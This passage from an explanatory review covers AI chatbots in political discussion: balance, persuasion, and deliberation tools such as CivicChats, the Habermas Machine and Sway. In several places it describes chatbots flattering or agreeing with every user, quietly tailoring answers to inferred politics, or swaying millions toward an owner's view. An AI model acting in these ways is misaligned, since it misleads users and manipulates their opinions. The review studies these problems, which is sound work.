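
That comparison detects a chatbot with a political lean but not one that flatters everybody, because a chatbot that gave each side a glowing, one-sided essay would treat them equally. Anthropic also measures how often replies acknowledge opposing views, which helps distinguish a balanced chatbot from one that agrees with everyone.

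### Objecting, balancing and persuading

A company could go further and have its chatbot object to every political opinion a user states. But people tend to trust a chatbot less when it contradicts them, and the chatbot would also argue against users who are right.

Always giving both sides equal space can mislead people about settled facts. Suppose ten equally good, independent studies test a claim, and nine of them support it. As in the gun licence example, each study doubles the odds for its side. A reader who starts out thinking the claim is 50% likely to be true ends up at odds of 256 to 1 (2⁸ to 1), or 99.6%, after reading all ten studies, but stays at 50% after reading only one from each side.

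OpenAI tries to have ChatGPT give each position attention according to how much evidence supports it and how widely people accept it. But popularity is a poor guide to how many immigrants a country ought to admit, and Mill thought minority opinions most needed encouragement. So a chatbot should probably weigh the evidence on how immigration affects wages, but give the strongest case on each side of the admissions question, even if one side is unpopular.

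A chatbot that argues well also has power over people's opinions. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which chatbots often changed more minds on political issues than professional debaters paid to persuade. The chatbots did this by producing large numbers of factual claims and reasons. If a chatbot with 100 million users swayed 1% of them in the same direction, it would change a million people's minds. Human persuaders argue for different positions, so some of their influence cancels out.

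Care is needed with AI opponents too, because one that moderates extreme views could equally well push people toward whatever position its owner prefers. A user who asks for a counterargument at least expects one, unlike a user whose chatbot argues without being asked.

### Who chooses the slant?

*Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* quotes Trump administration guidance on the AI that federal agencies buy. The guidance tells developers not to deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

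The exception permits a slanted answer when someone asks for one. It is less clear whether the exception covers a chatbot that infers the user's politics from old conversations and adapts its answers without saying so. The essay argues against this undisclosed personalization and proposes a menu of perspectives instead. After a neutral answer, the person who wrote about wages could ask to see the issue from, say, a libertarian or a progressive point of view, and would know which one they were reading.

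The essay also reports a survey in which Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans preferred the reverse, but both groups liked neutral answers most. This makes neutral answers look more attractive to companies. The result is consistent with the evidence that people dislike disagreement, because a neutral answer to a question is much easier to accept than a reply that says their opinion is wrong.

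A menu lets people pick their own side every time. Ghosh and colleagues would instead show several personas at once. The opinion about wages might get replies from a union organiser, an employer and a recent immigrant. This makes the other views harder to miss, but it also gives people more to read. The researchers acknowledge that few studies have tested such interfaces with real users. A company would also have to decide which personas to include and make sure that none is a caricature.

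### Thinking an issue through alone

A general chatbot has to serve people who want a recipe as well as people who want an argument. Researchers at the University of Chicago and the Australian National University built *CivicChats* specifically to help Americans think about ballot measures, which are proposed laws or constitutional changes that citizens vote on directly.

Suppose a state is voting on whether employers must check that every new worker is legally allowed to work in the country. The person who worries about wages could discuss the measure in three modes:

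- The question-and-answer mode explains what the measure would do and the main considerations on each side.
- The argumentative mode makes a strong case against the user's position, perhaps that the checks would wrongly flag some legal workers and burden small firms.
- The reflective mode asks what the position depends on. It might ask whether the user would still support the measure if it had no effect on wages.

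Users who answer yes to the last question learn that wages weren't their main reason, and those who answer no have a factual claim to check. Users can record their voting intention as yes, no or undecided, and change it as they go. The chatbot supplies questions and arguments without recommending a vote.

To check how the chatbot behaves, the team has a separate language model read whole conversations and mark them against a checklist. The checklist covers, for example, whether the chatbot was even-handed in the question-and-answer mode and whether it challenged users without manipulating them in the other modes. This is a sensible way to catch sycophancy, but a chatbot could meet every item on the checklist without the voter learning anything.

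The team is running a preregistered study of what voters gain from the three modes. It compares them with alternatives that don't involve a chatbot, and tests how well people understand the measure, how confident they are and how well they justify their position. A follow-up a month later will test whether any gains last. UChicago News' *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes the study as still recruiting participants, so there are no results for voters yet.

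The best evidence for the reflective mode comes from the experiment by Li, Qian and colleagues, in which a chatbot that asked similar questions improved the group discussions that followed. This is some reason to expect CivicChats to help people who later talk to someone, but it is weaker evidence about people who vote without doing so.

Tools like this also depend on voters choosing to use them, and the people who would gain most from the argumentative mode may never select it. The CivicChats team also finds that instructions to challenge people are often fragile. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots drift noticeably from an assigned persona within about eight turns, so a chatbot that starts as a firm critic may become more agreeable as the conversation continues.

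### Rewording a message to an opponent

Argyle and colleagues ran an early experiment on using AI to help people talk to each other. They used GPT-3 and ran it in October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. They recruited 1,574 people and paired those who wanted stricter US gun laws with those who didn't. In some pairs, one person had an AI assistant, which offered three alternatives to their message at every other turn before it was sent. One restated the partner's point, another acknowledged that the partner could reasonably see things differently, and the third only made the message more polite. People could send a suggestion, edit it or keep their own words, and they accepted about two thirds of the suggestions.

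In a discussion about immigration, someone might type, "You obviously don't care about people on low pay." The assistant could remove the accusation but keep the objection by suggesting, "It sounds as if you want newcomers to have a fair chance. I'm worried about what happens to people on low pay."

The people receiving the messages benefited most. Those whose partner had been offered at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points better than people in ordinary chats did. They also scored 2.5 points higher on respect for opponents in general, rising to about 6 points in conversations long enough for four suggestions. People who used the assistant showed a similar increase in respect but didn't rate the conversation better.

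The 6-point figure is somewhat uncertain because only 44% of participants were in chats that lasted the full intended length, and the comparison assumes that the suggestions didn't affect who stayed. Nearly three months later, the researchers found no lasting effect.

The experiment also shows that the same words can have different effects depending on who sends them. "I can see you care a lot about this issue" is empty praise from a chatbot that goes on to agree with everything, but it may help people listen when it comes from an opponent who really disagrees with them. They may give the sentence less credit, however, if they discover that a machine wrote it.

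Later work has tried to get the benefits of courtesy in other ways. Hruschka and Appel made the AI opponent courteous, and the researchers at Brigham Young University now use AI to coach people before a difficult conversation.

### Drafting a statement for the group

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to help small groups find a position that their members could share. Their system, the Habermas Machine, works like this:

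1. Each person writes a short opinion on a question.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system runs a simulated election with those rankings, and the group sees the winner or the top few.
5. People rank the statements and criticise the winner, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms.

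The election matters because it can find a statement that few people put first but most can accept. Suppose five people discuss immigration and the system drafts three statements: admit fewer workers, admit more workers, or admit more workers but make employers pay them the going wage. Two people put "fewer" first, two put "more" first, and one puts the wage rule first. If the other four all put the wage rule second, it beats each alternative by three votes to two, even though only one person put it first. Someone who wanted fewer workers because of wages doesn't get their first choice, but the winning statement addresses their concern.

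Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided after the process. The researchers removed parts of the system to test their effects and found that the simulated election contributed most to the quality of the statements. The first statements gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to the number of people who held them, but the versions revised after the criticisms gave minority views somewhat more weight than their share.

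A group can endorse a false statement, however, because the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. If all five people wrongly believe that immigration has halved wages, the machine may write that into the group's position. It could also misjudge what some people want, especially those who struggle to put their views in writing. People can correct these errors when they criticize the draft, but only if they notice them.

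The system also does much of the deliberating for participants. They write to it, and it looks for terms they can all accept, so they get less practice in answering each other and proposing compromises. More recent systems such as Habermolt take over even more of this work by having AI agents deliberate for their users.

### Adding what nobody has said

*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) describes a bot with a narrower role, which is to raise arguments a group has missed. The bot compares the group's conversation with a prepared list of arguments after two, five and eight minutes. Each time, it picks a missing argument at random and introduces it with "Have you considered" and a short explanation. It doesn't take a side or ask anyone to respond. If everyone was talking about wages, it might bring up the shortage of care workers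 or the cost of housing.

In two preregistered experiments with 4,397 people in total, groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. The table shows the average number of different arguments mentioned per group.

| How the bot appeared | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Participant | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Moderator | 16.2 | 17.4 |
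| AI participant | not tested | 16.4 |
| AI moderator | not tested | 16.6 |

The bot worked most reliably when it appeared as a moderator. In the second experiment, neither version that presented it as a participant significantly increased the number of arguments individuals made. Telling people that the bot was an AI made no significant difference, which supports labelling such bots honestly.

Groups with the bot mentioned only one or two more arguments than groups without it, even though the bot could introduce three in each discussion. People may simply have repeated or answered some of the bot's points, and there is no sign that it led them to think of many others. But the bot was built to get people to consider arguments they would have missed, and doing so is still useful.

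Vuk and colleagues had also expected the bot to make participation more equal and discussions feel more representative, but participation stayed as unequal as before. In the second experiment, people in most of the bot groups found the discussion less representative, and people in all of them felt that opportunities to contribute were less balanced. Perhaps the bot took up space in a short conversation, or reminded people of views that nobody in the group held.

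Immigration would be a harder test than healthcare AI, on which most people don't have a party line. The researchers drew up their list of claims with help from 66 experts from politics, universities and civil society, but on immigration, opponents would probably argue about which claims belong on the list. Whoever writes it has some power over the discussion, although a published list is much easier to inspect than a language model's choice of what to emphasise.

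### From practice to a real opponent

*The Disagreement Lab* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes two tools, Sway and Civil Disco, that use AI to connect people with others who disagree with them. Sway pairs students who disagree for private text conversations, in which an AI facilitator helps them examine their reasoning. More than 100 educational institutions in North America have used it. The student who wants fewer immigrants would have to explain the wage argument to someone who wants more, and respond to what that person said.

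Sway measures success by whether students understand the other person's reasoning, which is closer to a deliberation skill than a change of opinion is. Its founder, Simon Cullen, says that in almost 14,000 conversations, close to half of participants were surprised by the quality of the other side's arguments or reasons. This is encouraging, but it comes from the founder and has no comparison group, so students might have been just as surprised without the AI facilitator. A fair trial would pair all the students in the same way and give only half the pairs a facilitator.

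Both people also have to turn up, so this design takes more time than a chatbot that is always available. Universities can set such a conversation as coursework, but most adults have no teacher to require it. A platform also needs enough people on each side, and those who volunteer may be the ones who least need the practice.

Civil Disco tries to make it easier to start a conversation with someone who disagrees. Users explore an issue, practise against an AI debate partner and get coaching before they talk to a real person. The person with the wage argument could learn from the AI that the evidence on average wages is weak, and then make a more careful argument to the real person about workers who didn't finish high school.

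Civil Disco is well placed to test whether skills practised with AI carry over to conversations with people. Its designers could send a random half of users straight to the human conversation and have raters compare how well the two halves listen and argue. They could also ask the human opponents, who wouldn't know which users had practised, whether they felt understood.
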